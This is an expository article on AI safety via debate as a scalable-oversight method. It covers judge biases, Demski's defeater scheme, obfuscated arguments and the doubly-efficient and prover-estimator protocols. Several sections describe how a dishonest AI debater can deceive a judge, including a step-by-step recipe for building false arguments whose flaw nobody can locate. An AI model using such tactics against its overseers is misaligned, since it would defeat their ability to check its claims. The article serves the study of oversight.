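In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list biased judgement and limited expertise among five bottlenecks in human supervision. Irving and colleagues raised both worries in 2018.

Their first worry was belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion already seems true. For example, people may accept "all flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers", although dogs also need water and aren't flowers. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob's reply may depend on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. A debate follows only one line of argument, so the judge may never hear why the premise is true.

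Style can also influence judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that devices such as jargon and extra length moved human verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

AI judges can fail even after reading the correct refutation. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) examines 12 debates on logic problems that its strongest judge decided wrongly. A logical error by the judge caused the wrong decision in 11 of them, often after the honest debater had identified the flaw in its opponent's argument.

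Irving and colleagues suggest several remedies for biased judges: using juries, giving more weight to people who judge well, improving the instructions, letting judges practice, and avoiding questions that people judge badly. They cite research in which people scored higher on science tests when the instructions asked about knowledge instead of belief. The debaters will also learn to influence the judge's bias, which helps if a bias is easier to reduce than to amplify and hurts otherwise.

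The complexity argument suggests that above some threshold of judging ability, the debaters' capabilities become the main limit. Shah and colleagues credit Irving and Askell (2019) with the idea that debate helps only judges who meet such a minimum. Nobody has shown that people meet this minimum on every kind of question developers might want to use debate for.

An unbiased judge may still lack the expertise to follow a debate. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long. Alice says that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729, and Bob replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. The judge understands none of this, so the debaters narrow their dispute to a single inference about mathematical objects called functors. They agree that a certain "free" functor is the left adjoint of a "forgetful" one, that forgetful functors are unique, and that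 left adjoints are unique too. Alice denies that the free functor is therefore unique. A judge who has never heard of functors can still see that this follows, and rule for Bob. Alice can't go back and reject one of the agreed statements, because she said the lemma was the *first* mistake.

Irving and colleagues expect this example to leave readers uneasy, with good reason. Mathematicians normally call left adjoints unique only "up to isomorphism", meaning there can be several that differ in inessential ways. If "unique" has that sense in the statement about left adjoints and means "the only one" in the conclusion, the inference fails. A judge who goes only by the form of the argument won't notice. The honest debater has to point out the change of meaning, and the judge has to understand the explanation.

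An honest debater can beat a simple falsehood by finding a hole in it, which is easier than teaching the judge the whole of a complicated truth. Imagine an eighteenth-century judge who believes that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. The honest debater could point out that metals get heavier when they burn, which the judge could confirm by weighing some metal before and after. The dishonest debater could reply that phlogiston has negative weight, and the honest one would then look for a hole in that claim. This works if the judge keeps listening and can recognise each hole. A judge who can't may take a debater's word for it. *When does debate help a weak judge?* recommends checking whether a judge uses a critique to verify a claim or treats the critique as testimony.

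Some arguments are hard to judge because their strength comes from many weak pieces of evidence. Suppose ten independent clues are each twice as likely if a suspect is guilty as if they are innocent. Together they multiply the odds of guilt by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. In debate, refuting one of the opponent's points is enough to win, so a dishonest debater could pick one clue and correctly say that it proves little.

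Irving and colleagues would have debaters state how strong each point is, so that the other side can attack a weak clue only if its strength was overstated. But the judge's last step is then to decide whether the stated strength is right. If each of the ten clues is only 1.5 times as likely under guilt as under innocence, together they multiply the odds of guilt by about 58, far less than the 1,024 they would give if each were twice as likely. A judge who can't tell 2 from 1.5 can't settle that dispute. Irving and colleagues say experiments are needed here because people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

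A judge also needs facts that the debaters can't fake. Nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if the coin is never revealed. In an informal game that Irving and colleagues built, two people argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each can reveal one pixel to the judge. They can say anything about the other pixels. If Alice says a certain pixel is green and Bob knows it isn't, he can reveal it and win. If he doesn't, he has in effect admitted that she is right. So most facts can stay hidden as long as either side could reveal them. In a debate about what somebody privately intended ten years ago, there may be no fact that either side could reveal to settle the matter.

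Finally, some questions may not break into parts that a person can check. According to a comment on Abram Demski's essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, the usual argument for debate requires every correct answer to have a tree of smaller questions below it. It also requires that a person can verify the answers at the bottom, and each higher answer when given the ones beneath it. The debaters find the tree, so the person doesn't have to. But an experienced doctor may correctly sense that a patient is seriously ill without anyone being able to divide that judgement into steps. Irving and colleagues admit that people routinely reason with concepts they can't formalise, and that questions involving such concepts are challenging to debate.

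### Rewarding an admission of ignorance

When the judge can't settle a question, the safest outcome is for the debate to make that clear. Irving and colleagues therefore want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. In the holiday debate, Alice could say that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. Bob would then have to find an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska could offset or make hard to compare.

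The same idea works for debates that would take too long. Suppose the question is who wins a complicated board game under perfect play, and the debate allows 100 moves. Alice can say that 100 moves won't settle it. The debaters then play, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. Bob refutes her if he wins within 100 moves; otherwise, she has shown that her ignorance was justified.

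The judge has to reward admissions of ignorance by the right amount. If they win too easily, the best strategy is to argue that nobody can know anything. Developers would notice if debaters did this constantly. They might not notice if the reward were too small and debaters failed to admit ignorance when they should, because an opponent couldn't win by pointing this out.

This reply works well for the hidden coin, since the judge knows that they haven't seen it. It helps much less with systematic errors. A judge who is sure that 51 is prime sees no reason to reward a debater for calling the matter undecidable. The honest debater could argue that people often misjudge such numbers, but the judge would then have to decide that point correctly. Irving and colleagues consider honest ignorance acceptable but warn that successful lies "could be disastrous", and the systematic errors that matter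 most let lies succeed.

### Every bad argument has an explanation

Demski's essay argues that debate can work even if the judge makes mistakes along the way. It starts from Stuart Armstrong's conjecture that if an outcome is terrible by human standards, there is some way to explain to people why. Demski calls such an explanation a defeater. Training an AI system to produce defeaters wouldn't be enough, because the system could learn to argue convincingly against anything. So Demski adds that every bad argument has an explanation of why it is bad, and so does every bad explanation.

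In the debate, one of two AI systems makes a proposal, and the two then take turns objecting or conceding. After each turn, the judge decides whether the new objection would succeed if nobody answered it. If so, the objector gets 1 point and the other side loses 2. A side that concedes loses no further points.

In Demski's example, someone asks what to do with a $100 bill. One AI system suggests buying a kitten. The other convinces the judge otherwise by objecting that the person may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and proposes buying doughnuts for colleagues instead. The first system replies that a friend would take the kitten, and that the colleagues are too health-conscious to eat many doughnuts. The judge changes sides and the second system concedes. The judge was wrong halfway through, but this did no harm because the first system corrected the mistake.

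The scoring is meant to discourage false objections. Suppose a debater gains 1 point by convincing the judge of a false objection. The debate ends there with probability *p*, and the debater keeps the point. Otherwise, an honest opponent exposes the objection and the debater loses 2 points, for a net loss of 1. The expected score is 2*p* − 1, which is negative when *p* is below one half. If the debater lost only 1 point when exposed, the expected score would be *p*, and a false objection would always be worth trying.

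This approach handles a judge who thinks 51 is prime. Bob says that 51 is 3 × 17, and the judge multiplies and corrects the mistake. The judge's first reaction can be wrong, but the judge still has to get the multiplication right, and a judge who rejected it would need another explanation. To be useful, an explanation must not only exist but eventually convince this particular judge.

Demski also considers the case where every argument, good or bad, has a false objection that convinces the judge at first. Honesty can still be an equilibrium, since a debater facing an honest opponent does best by being honest. But the game may have many other equilibria, and a debater who doesn't trust its opponent may concede early to avoid losing more points. By Demski's estimate, refuting a lie is worthwhile only if the refutation is more than twice as likely to succeed as a dishonest reply to it. If a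 true refutation convinces the judge 60% of the time and the liar then defeats it in 35% of all cases, the expected score is 0.6 − 2 × 0.35 = −0.1, so the honest debater does better to leave the lie unchallenged.

After a discussion with Rohin Shah, Demski added a concession to the essay that the judge can't tell honest play from dishonest play if a dishonest debater can always find another convincing reply. Shah thought one has to assume that the convincing lies run out. Demski would prefer to assume only that they are harder to find during training. Under either assumption, truth needs an advantage with the judge that the existence of explanations doesn't provide. Under Shah's, the debate reaches a point where the judge is right and the liar has no convincing reply left, which is single-step verifiability with more chances to correct the judge along the way.

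Demski's approach also gives up much of debate's theoretical power. In the prime debate, the judge accepts any count that Bob doesn't challenge, even though the judge can't verify it. Demski's judge assesses every claim on its merits and doesn't assume that either debater is honest. Demski's argument therefore supports debate only for problems in NP, where the judge can check an answer once somebody presents it, and leaves it uncertain whether debate can solve problems in PSPACE. Demski suggests that a judge could recover some of the lost power by starting smaller debates to help decide the main one.

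The assumption about explanations is more plausible for values than for facts. If nobody could ever explain to people what was wrong with an outcome, it would be hard to say in what sense the outcome violated their values. But a claim about the number of primes below 2¹⁰⁰ can be false even if nobody can explain why. Even when a short explanation exists, the honest debater still has to find it.

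## Flaws that exist but that nobody can find

In the prime debate, Bob could lead the judge to 51 because he knew the true count for every range. If he had known only that the total was 18, he would still have known that Alice's 19 was false, but he would have had to guess which of her two halves to attack. If he guessed wrong even once, he would be attacking a range she had counted correctly. She could then answer truthfully to the end, and even a judge who never makes mistakes would rule for her.

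Alice's case would then be an obfuscated argument, meaning a false argument that both debaters may know is flawed, although neither can feasibly locate the flaw. But to refute a lie, Bob has to show the judge where it goes wrong. Theorem 1 avoids the problem by giving both debaters unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* credits Irving and others with raising the general difficulty years earlier. It adds, based on debates between people, that a liar can often build such arguments in ordinary language, and that they look much like honest ones.

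### Physics puzzles at OpenAI

The debates began in 2019, in the project that also produced cross-examination, and continued through 2020. People who understood physics played the part of the AI systems, and people who didn't acted as judges. Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little mathematics. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. (It stays the same.)

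One debater defended the right answer honestly and the other defended a clearly worse one. Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. They set the target this high because a small improvement over unaided judges wouldn't have shown a systematic advantage for honesty.

At first the debaters exchanged free-text messages of up to 350 characters, and workers from the online marketplace Mechanical Turk judged the debates. These remained unreliable even after the researchers switched to smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on each debate. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or asked new ones to regain control.

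The researchers therefore imposed a structure. In each round, both debaters backed their position with two to four claims totaling no more than 250 characters, then objected to each other's claims. The next round dealt with a single disputed objection, and whoever won the last round won the debate.

By August 2020 the team was ready for outsiders to attack the rules. In *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, Barnes asked for people who were "very good at argumentation and deception" to play against trained honest debaters, whom OpenAI paid $30 an hour. Judges had five minutes for the final round. To qualify, judges had to answer all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the puzzles would be hard for them.

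Dishonest debaters kept finding new tactics, and the researchers kept adding rules:

| Dishonest tactic | Rule added in response |
|---|---|
| Making true claims that are misleading together | The next round can be about whether the claims support the answer |
| Using a word in two senses | Cross-examination, with a teammate standing in for the debater's copy |
| Returning to the same question again and again | A debater must pay part of its score to choose the next topic |
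| Overstating a probability | Debaters score by how well their probabilities fit the outcome |

The last rule deals with a liar who gives a claim a 99.99% chance of being true when the honest figure is 98%. If the debater whose figure was closer to the outcome won, the liar would win 98% of the time. Under a logarithmic score, the liar gains about 0.02 points over an honest debater when the claim is true and loses about 5.3 when it is false, for an average loss of 0.09.

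Under the payment rule, an honest debater who knows where the mistake is can pay several times to steer the debate towards it, then recover those payments by exposing it. A dishonest debater can also pay to steer, but never reaches a mistake if its opponent hasn't made one. In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes described this as using the debaters' knowledge of where the mistake is, so that the judge doesn't have to guess. The rule therefore doesn't help when neither debater knows where the mistake is.

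### A lie that its own author couldn't refute

Barnes played both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was confident that, without friction, the water had to travel equally far from both, since otherwise somebody could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could appeal to Bernoulli's principle, which relates faster flow to lower pressure. The principle seemed to imply a higher pressure in one pipe, which should send its water further. On the honest side, Barnes was fairly sure that this was wrong but couldn't say which step was at fault.

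A judge might have found the point about perpetual motion more convincing anyway, but Barnes and colleagues didn't want to depend on the judge weighing two large arguments as wholes. They thought a judge who doesn't understand the subject would be more likely to succeed at deciding one very small claim.

Barnes and Christiano then set out to write such arguments on purpose, for puzzles about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. They found no easy way to locate the flaws without inspecting every step. They also give a recipe in formal logic. Suppose Alice must defend the claim that a ship is overloaded, and both debaters know that it isn't. She picks a statement that neither of them can settle and that has about an even chance of being true, such as "the crates in hold 3 contain machinery". She then makes two claims:

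1. The crates in hold 3 contain machinery.
2. If they contain machinery, the ship is overloaded.

In formal logic, "if *A*, then *B*" is false only when *A* is true and *B* is false. Since the ship isn't overloaded, exactly one of Alice's claims is false. It is the second if the crates contain machinery and the first if they don't. Bob knows this but still has only an even chance of picking the false one. Alice can support each claim with two more in the same way, using a new unsettled statement each time. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, exactly one of which is false, and Alice doesn't know which one either.

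Claims like the second would look odd to a judge. In the physics version, the liar chooses sub-claims that an honest debater could plausibly make. Each would probably be true if the false answer were right, and is about 50% likely to be true otherwise. After many repetitions, the liar either is defending something true or has collected enough relevant falsehoods to make the false answer easy to defend.

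There is little evidence that this works in practice. Barnes told Filan that the team had not robustly shown it by experiment. They had written a number of these arguments, looked them over, and concluded that somebody who practised could become good at it. Barnes could sometimes sense that a mechanics argument was suspicious because it used forces where energy would have been simpler, but in quantum physics she would have had no idea. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) go further and say that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in this work and that some debates will probably tend to end in it. The debate about the pipes supports the first claim, but the second is a conjecture, since people wrote these arguments and nobody had trained a model to win with them.

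### A number with two secret factors

Factoring is a cleaner example because one can calculate the honest debater's chances. Someone multiplies two secret primes of about 300 digits each and gives both debaters only the product, *N*. The question is whether *N* is prime.

Both debaters can quickly find out that the number isn't prime. For any prime *p* above 2, dividing 2ᵖ⁻¹ by *p* leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁵⁰ by 51 leaves a remainder of 4, so 51 can't be prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 3 and 17. The Miller–Rabin test, which is similar but more reliable, works on numbers with hundreds of digits. Finding the factors is much harder. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method that runs on an ordinary computer, and the RSA encryption system depends on this, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out.

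Alice claims that *N* is prime. The smaller secret prime must lie below the square root of *N*, so she splits the numbers from 2 up to the square root into *q* intervals and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob picks an interval, Alice splits it into *q* smaller ones, and they continue for *d* rounds until one number is left. The judge then divides *N* by that number without error.

Exactly one path leads to the factor. If Alice places her boundaries so that each interval seems equally likely to contain it, Bob's chance of choosing correctly is 1/*q* in each round of *q* intervals and *q*⁻ᵈ over *d* rounds. With ten intervals and six rounds, that is one in a million. Even if the debaters started again a thousand times, Bob would have only about a 0.1% chance of catching the lie. With 300-digit primes and ten intervals per round, the debate takes about 300 rounds and Bob's chance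 is about 10⁻³⁰⁰.

With unlimited computing power, Bob would factor *N* and win every time, so the weaker form of the winning-strategy claim still holds. The stronger form, that the honest debater can win with effort comparable to the opponent's, fails. To lie, Alice only has to give nine boundaries per round, or about 2,700 numbers in all, but to refute her, Bob has to solve a problem that is infeasible for both of them.

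A system trained to win has every reason to try this, though the contest claim could still hold on average if most dishonest debaters never did. A dishonest debater doesn't need to convince the judge. Buhl and colleagues describe obfuscated arguments as a way to force a draw in debates where a debater has to identify a flaw to win. Barnes told Filan that she worried about draws as much as losses, because a method that kept producing draws would be unusable.

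Bob could also defend his own answer by presenting the result of the test with a proof that the test is reliable. Alice could then copy his complaint and say that the proof contains a mistake she can't locate. Barnes and Christiano don't think this would work here, because the proof is fairly short and Bob might persuade the judge that a mistake in it would be far easier to find than a factor of *N*. Alice's failure to find a mistake would then count against her. Barnes and Christiano use the example only as a simple illustration, and regard the physics arguments as the real difficulty because nothing about those looks suspicious.

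### Why distrust doesn't solve it

A judge could refuse to believe any long argument that the opponent says has a hidden flaw. That would defeat Alice's case about *N*, but it would also let her defeat sound arguments by claiming that they have hidden flaws.

Suppose a sound argument has 1,000 steps, all of which must hold, and a false argument of the same length has one wrong step. If the judge checks 20 random steps of each, the sound argument passes, and the false one also passes 98% of the time. The judge would have to check 950 steps to have a 95% chance of finding the wrong one. A judge who could check that many would have little need for a debate. The debaters could write out their arguments in full, and a model trained to imitate a human judge could read every line.

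Honest arguments do get this long. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of the honest argument for each of two puzzles, and each already had around 30 statements. Where the debaters still disagreed, they were at most as far apart as roughly 100% and 96%, and a judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano call this probably unreasonable.

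An expert may have reached the answer quickly, using concepts and instincts that the judge lacks. To convince the judge, the expert has to justify those instincts or replace them with many small steps. Even an honest argument therefore often differs from how the debater came to believe the answer, so the judge can't spot a liar by looking for that mismatch.

In the comments on Barnes and Christiano's post, one reader suggested that the honest debater could start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. Someone replied, agreeing that this was the obvious next step, but noted that the honest debater may suspect obfuscation only because the approach feels messy to a person who has worked through many physics problems. That is hard to prove to a layperson. Another reader suggested requiring both debaters to write out their full arguments first and letting each quote the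 other's, which works only for arguments short enough to write down.

This is a large loss in terms of complexity classes. Debate with cross-examination can solve problems in NEXP if the debaters have unlimited computation. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, judges can trust only answers in MA. Like NP, MA requires somebody to present a proof of polynomial length, but the checker may use random numbers and accept a small chance of error.

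Spot checks do work on robust arguments, which a few mistakes wouldn't overturn. Li and colleagues give the example of a claim that is true if most published studies support it. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 studies do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 don't, and Bob has about a one in four chance of finding one of those errors by checking one of the 66 at random. If she says only 50 do, a single error could change the result, and his chance may be as low as one in 50. Over three levels of such claims, Bob's chances fall to about one in 60 and one in 125,000.

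Li and colleagues prove a lower limit on the number of questions needed under black-box judgement. Even when an honest Bob helps the judge, the number they need grows in proportion to the odds against a lucky guess. Better debating rules alone therefore can't solve the problem of fragile arguments.

### How serious Barnes and Christiano thought it was

Barnes and Christiano call their earlier hope for debate "overly optimistic". They had hoped that, even without unlimited computing power, an AI system with clever internal shortcuts could spell out any part of its reasoning on request, so that people could trust an enormous argument after seeing a little of it. They now think debate might still verify arguments too large for a person to follow alone, but that these may have to be small compared with the computation used for training. In their view, many important decisions can't be justified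 by arguments that are small or robust enough.

Barnes told Filan in 2021 that the problem makes debate "significantly less powerful than we were hoping". She thought changes to the rules had fixed ambiguity and several other problems, but that this one needed a different approach. Her main example was knowledge that a model gains from experience. Suppose a model relies on a rule of thumb because it worked throughout training. To defend the rule in a debate, the model would have to give figures for how well the rule worked on each half of the training data, then on each quarter, and so on. An efficient model wouldn't have kept those records, so neither debater could identify a wrong figure.

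Barnes and Christiano saw two ways forward. One was to find ways for people to trust what a model has learned from data without checking it through debate. They were already exploring this, though Barnes said they had nothing in mind that seemed likely to work yet. The other was to find a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably locate the flaws. Doubly-efficient debate and prover-estimator debate are later attempts at protocols in which hiding a flaw gives a debater no advantage. Buhl and colleagues still listed the absence of obfuscated arguments among the key assumptions of their 2025 safety case.

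## Two protocols that let the honest side win at comparable computing cost

An obfuscated argument works because Alice chooses how to split her claim into parts, and Bob then has to name a false part. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras have proposed two protocols that change this. In doubly-efficient debate, both debaters follow a procedure fixed in advance, so Alice can't invent a split that hides her mistake. In prover-estimator debate, Alice can split her claim as she likes, but Bob only has to estimate how likely each part is to be true, and Alice has to show where his estimates are wrong.

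### What it means for truth to be easier

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* defines the goal for yes-or-no questions. Alice argues for "yes" and Bob for "no". The judge is a fast program that can put a few questions to a person. A protocol specifies an honest strategy for each debater, and these strategies must meet two conditions:

- **Completeness:** if the true answer is "yes", an honest Alice wins with probability at least *c*, whatever Bob does.
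- **Soundness:** if the true answer is "no", Alice wins with probability at most *s* against an honest Bob, whatever she does.

Here *c* is above one half and *s* is below it. If people always answer the same question the same way, the protocols reach *c* = 1 and *s* = 0, so the honest debater always wins.

The honest strategies must run within a time limit, yet win even against dishonest strategies that need unlimited computing time. The paper calls this a formalization of the idea that debates should make it "easier to tell the truth than to lie". This is the stronger form of the winning-strategy claim. A protocol is doubly efficient if the honest debaters need only polynomial time and the judge needs far less. Ideally, the number of questions people are asked stays the same however long the debaters' computation is.

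### Writing out every step

Suppose the question is whether caffeine helps college students learn. Both debaters receive the same instructions: find the relevant studies, discard any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured exam results after at least six weeks, and run a specified statistical analysis. Some of these steps call for human judgement, such as deciding whether a flaw is clear. The debate then has three steps:

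1. Alice carries out the instructions and writes down the result of every step.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and the earlier results it depends on.
3. The judge reads only those entries and checks the step, asking a person if it calls for human judgement.

Bob finds the mistake by carrying out the instructions himself and comparing his record with Alice's. If her final answer is wrong, the two records must differ somewhere. The first entry where they differ is a mistake by Alice, because all the entries before it are correct. Bob therefore does about as much work as an honest Alice would. For a procedure of *T* steps, each honest debater needs time proportional to *T* log *T*, and the judge asks a person at most one question.

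This prevents obfuscation because Bob can perform every step in the record himself. Alice couldn't use her intervals from the factoring example, since writing them out as single divisions would take about 10³⁰⁰ steps.

The debaters also need to know what a person would say at each step. During training they predict this, and a real person answers only the judge's question, so little human work is needed. But the proof assumes that the predictions are accurate and the human answers are correct. The paper acknowledges that the first assumption may overestimate the debaters' ability.

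The instructions don't have to contain the solution. A researcher could ask Alice to devise her own plan for studying caffeine and justify it. The fixed procedure would be to check each step of the plan and its justification, then carry out the plan. Bob doesn't need to be able to devise the plan himself, as long as he can check it. With this addition, the protocol covers any problem whose solution a person could verify by reading a long but feasible argument.

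### When people give different answers

People often disagree about whether a study is flawed. If three quarters of them would say it is, two honest debaters could write down different answers, so a difference between their records wouldn't show that either had lied. A dishonest Alice could also write down whichever answer suited her each time, like the debater who reported a thousand heads from a fair coin.

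The stochastic version of the protocol has the debaters draw each uncertain answer together:

1. Alice states the probability that a person would call the study flawed, say 75%.
2. Alice asks a separate copy of Bob for a random number between 0 and 1, and Bob asks a separate copy of Alice for another.
3. They add the numbers and drop the whole-number part. For example, 0.62 and 0.71 add up to 1.33, which leaves 0.33.
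4. If the result is 0.75 or less, Alice records "flawed". Otherwise, she records "not flawed".
5. If Bob thinks that 75% is wrong, he stops the debate. The judge then asks many people, and Alice wins if the share who answer "flawed" is close enough to 75%.

If Bob never stops the debate, the last entry in the record decides who wins. As long as one debater chooses its numbers at random, the results are random, so the other debater can't control them.

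Alice could still misstate every probability by an amount too small for the judge to notice. Over a million steps, errors of one in a million could add up to a large change in the final answer. The theorem therefore requires that if no human probability changes by more than δ, the probability of a final "yes" changes by less than *K*δ, for some fixed *K*. With *K* = 2, misstating every human probability by one percentage point changes the probability of a final "yes" by less than two points.

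Under this condition, the honest debater wins at least 60% of the time. Repeating the debate 101 times and taking the majority verdict would raise that to about 98%.

The number of human answers needed grows with *K*² but not with the length of the procedure. Even for *K* = 1, the constants in the published protocol imply roughly 20 million answers to settle one disputed step. The theorem is mainly about how the required resources grow, and it doesn't establish that the protocol is practical. The researchers also checked a version of the theorem, with different constants, using the proof assistant Lean.

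### The cost of a complete record

Alice has to write out the whole argument in steps a person could check, and Bob has to go through all of it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this a significant sacrifice in their later work on prover-estimator debate. Their example is an AI system that proposes a large change to a program. In a recursive debate, where the debaters keep splitting the disputed claim, a critic might say that one function returns the wrong value. The system traces through the function, and the dispute narrows to which version of a library is in use, which the judge can look up. In doubly-efficient debate, the system must first document why every part of the code works.

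If an argument splits ten ways at each of ten levels, it has 10 billion pieces at the bottom. A recursive debate follows a single path down to one of them, while a doubly-efficient debate needs all 10 billion. Some conclusions may have no argument short enough to write out. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* lists as an open problem whether debate can cover such conclusions and still give the honest side an efficient strategy.

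### A debater who only estimates

Prover-estimator debate returns to splitting claims. In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) compare an obfuscated argument to a program whose author has put all the logic into one giant function. The program is probably full of bugs, but a reviewer can't say where they are, and the author probably can't either. A sensible reviewer would still doubt the code.

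Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. She first answers the question, and he gives a probability that the answer is "yes". Alice receives a small initial reward, which is larger on average the more probability Bob gave to her answer. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. She splits the claim into *q* subclaims.
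3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim, which may depend on the answers to the ones before it.
4. A program draws answers to the subclaims at random, using Bob's probabilities, and works out whether they make the current claim true.
5. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
6. She picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim.

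In the last round, the judge decides the remaining claim directly, and Alice gains or loses depending on how Bob's probability compares with the judge's answer. Bob always loses what Alice gains.

For example, Bob says a bridge has a 30% chance of being safe, and Alice says this is too low. If his estimates for the subclaims imply a 90% chance, she gains 0.6 times the stake for that round, on average. If she had said 30% was too high, she would have lost the same amount.

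### How Bob survives a hidden flaw

Suppose Alice makes a false claim that rests on ten subclaims, all of which must hold. Exactly one is false, and neither debater can tell which. In the earlier protocol, Bob had to guess which, with a 10% chance of being right. In the new one, he can say that the main claim is certainly false and give each subclaim a 1/*q*, or 10%, chance of being the false one.

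Bob's estimates have to be consistent with each other. If he treated the subclaims as independent, the probability that all ten are true would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. That contradicts his 0% for the main claim, and Alice could gain by calling 0% too low. So Bob makes each estimate depend on the previous answers. The first subclaim has a 1/10 chance of being false. If it is true, the second has a 1/9 chance, and so on. If the first nine are true, the tenth must be false. Once the program has drawn a false subclaim, Bob says that the rest are true. Each set of ten answers then contains exactly one false subclaim, which is consistent with his 0% for the main claim.

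Alice must now pick a subclaim and say whether Bob's 90% is too low or too high. Suppose she says it is too low and the judge will decide that subclaim next. She gains 0.1 if the subclaim is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false. Her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Saying the estimate is too high also gains her nothing on average. If she splits the subclaim into ten more and hides the possible flaw again, Bob can give each new subclaim a 1/100 chance of being false.

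This defence fails if Alice knows which subclaim is false and Bob doesn't. She could pick it, call his 90% too high, and gain 0.9 for pointing out the flaw in her own argument. When a commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post raised the case of a better-informed Alice, Irving replied that the protocol assumes both debaters have access to the same heuristics, as two copies of one model would. He thinks Alice shouldn't be able to hide things from a similar model that can see her reasoning or context, but that a much stronger Alice could.

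Real arguments can contain many flaws, and some may be easier to guess than others. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can still find probabilities that Alice can't tell from the truth, on average over the questions. The proof starts with a Bob who gives every combination of answers the same probability. If Alice could run a test that reveals a difference between his probabilities and the true answers, the proof adjusts the probabilities to reduce that difference. After a limited number of adjustments, no such test is left. Bob's strategy consists of these adjustments, and each one uses Alice's strategy, so the computation he needs is a limited multiple of hers.

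Nobody could carry out this construction, because every adjustment requires knowing the true answers. It shows that a suitable Bob exists, but training would still have to find him. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models on a version of the protocol and saw no reliable learning, although they didn't test it on obfuscated arguments.

The multiple can also be large. The proof's bound on Bob's cost contains a factor of at least 4^*q*, where *q* is the number of subclaims. This factor is about a million for ten subclaims and a 60-digit number for 99. The theorem treats *q* as fixed, so the factor doesn't grow with the length of the question, and the costs are "comparable" in that technical sense. In practice, Bob might need far more computation than Alice.

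### Why some true arguments look like lies

Bob can use the same defence dishonestly. The contract is acceptable only if all its thousand clauses are fair. If they all are, Bob can still say that the contract is certainly unacceptable and give each clause a 1/1,000 chance of being the unfair one. He is then completely wrong about the contract but off by only 0.1 percentage points on each clause, so Alice can gain very little whichever clause she picks. An honest Bob would give exactly the same estimates if one unfair clause were hidden among the thousand.

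For an honest Alice to win, her argument must be stable, meaning that small errors about the subclaims can't add up to a large error about the main claim. An argument has stability ρ if Bob's error on the main claim can be at most ρ times his largest error on any subclaim. A lower ρ means a more robust argument. The contract has a stability of 1,000.

A majority vote over 99 studies, as in the earlier example, is more robust. Suppose the studies are drug trials and 66 of them favour the drug. The drug fails only if at least 17 of those 66, or about a quarter, are wrong. Even if Bob spreads his doubts evenly, he must be off by about 10 percentage points on at least one trial to be off by 40 about the drug. This argument has a stability of about 4. With only 50 favourable trials, the stability would be 50.

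The protocol handles the remaining build-up of errors by raising the stakes. Suppose that ρ is 4 and the debaters split the claim twice before the judge decides. The initial reward is worth up to 1/64, and the stakes in the three rounds are 1/16, 1/4 and 1. The main claim is true, but Bob gives it only a 68% chance, an error of 0.32. He can keep up the lie or start telling the truth at some point:

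| When Bob's error comes to light | Smallest error by then | Stake | Alice's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is truthful about the first set of subclaims | 0.32 | 1/16 | 0.02 |
| He is truthful about the second set | 0.08 | 1/4 | 0.02 |
| The judge decides the last claim | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 |

To stay consistent, Bob needs an error at least a quarter as large in the next round, where the stake is four times as high, so he gains nothing by delaying. By giving the true answer only 68%, he reduces Alice's initial reward by 0.32 × 1/64, or 0.005, but he later loses at least 0.02.

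### Theorem 6.1

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' main result, Theorem 6.1, has a completeness part and a soundness part. Let *A*(*x*) be Alice's answer to question *x*, *L*(*x*) the true answer, *V* her total payoff, and *d* the number of times the debaters split a claim.

The completeness part concerns an honest Alice. Suppose that, on all but a small fraction of questions, she can correctly answer every claim that arises and her argument has stability at most ρ. On those questions, her average payoff over the random draws satisfies

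E[*V*] ≥ 1/ρᵈ⁺¹,

whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has.

The soundness part covers every possible Alice. For each one there is a Bob, whose computing cost is a limited multiple of hers, who holds her average payoff over all questions to

E[*V*] ≤ P[*A*(*x*) = *L*(*x*)]/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η.

P[*A*(*x*) = *L*(*x*)] is the share of questions she answers correctly. Bob can make the error term η as small as he likes, but the computation he needs grows with 1/η².

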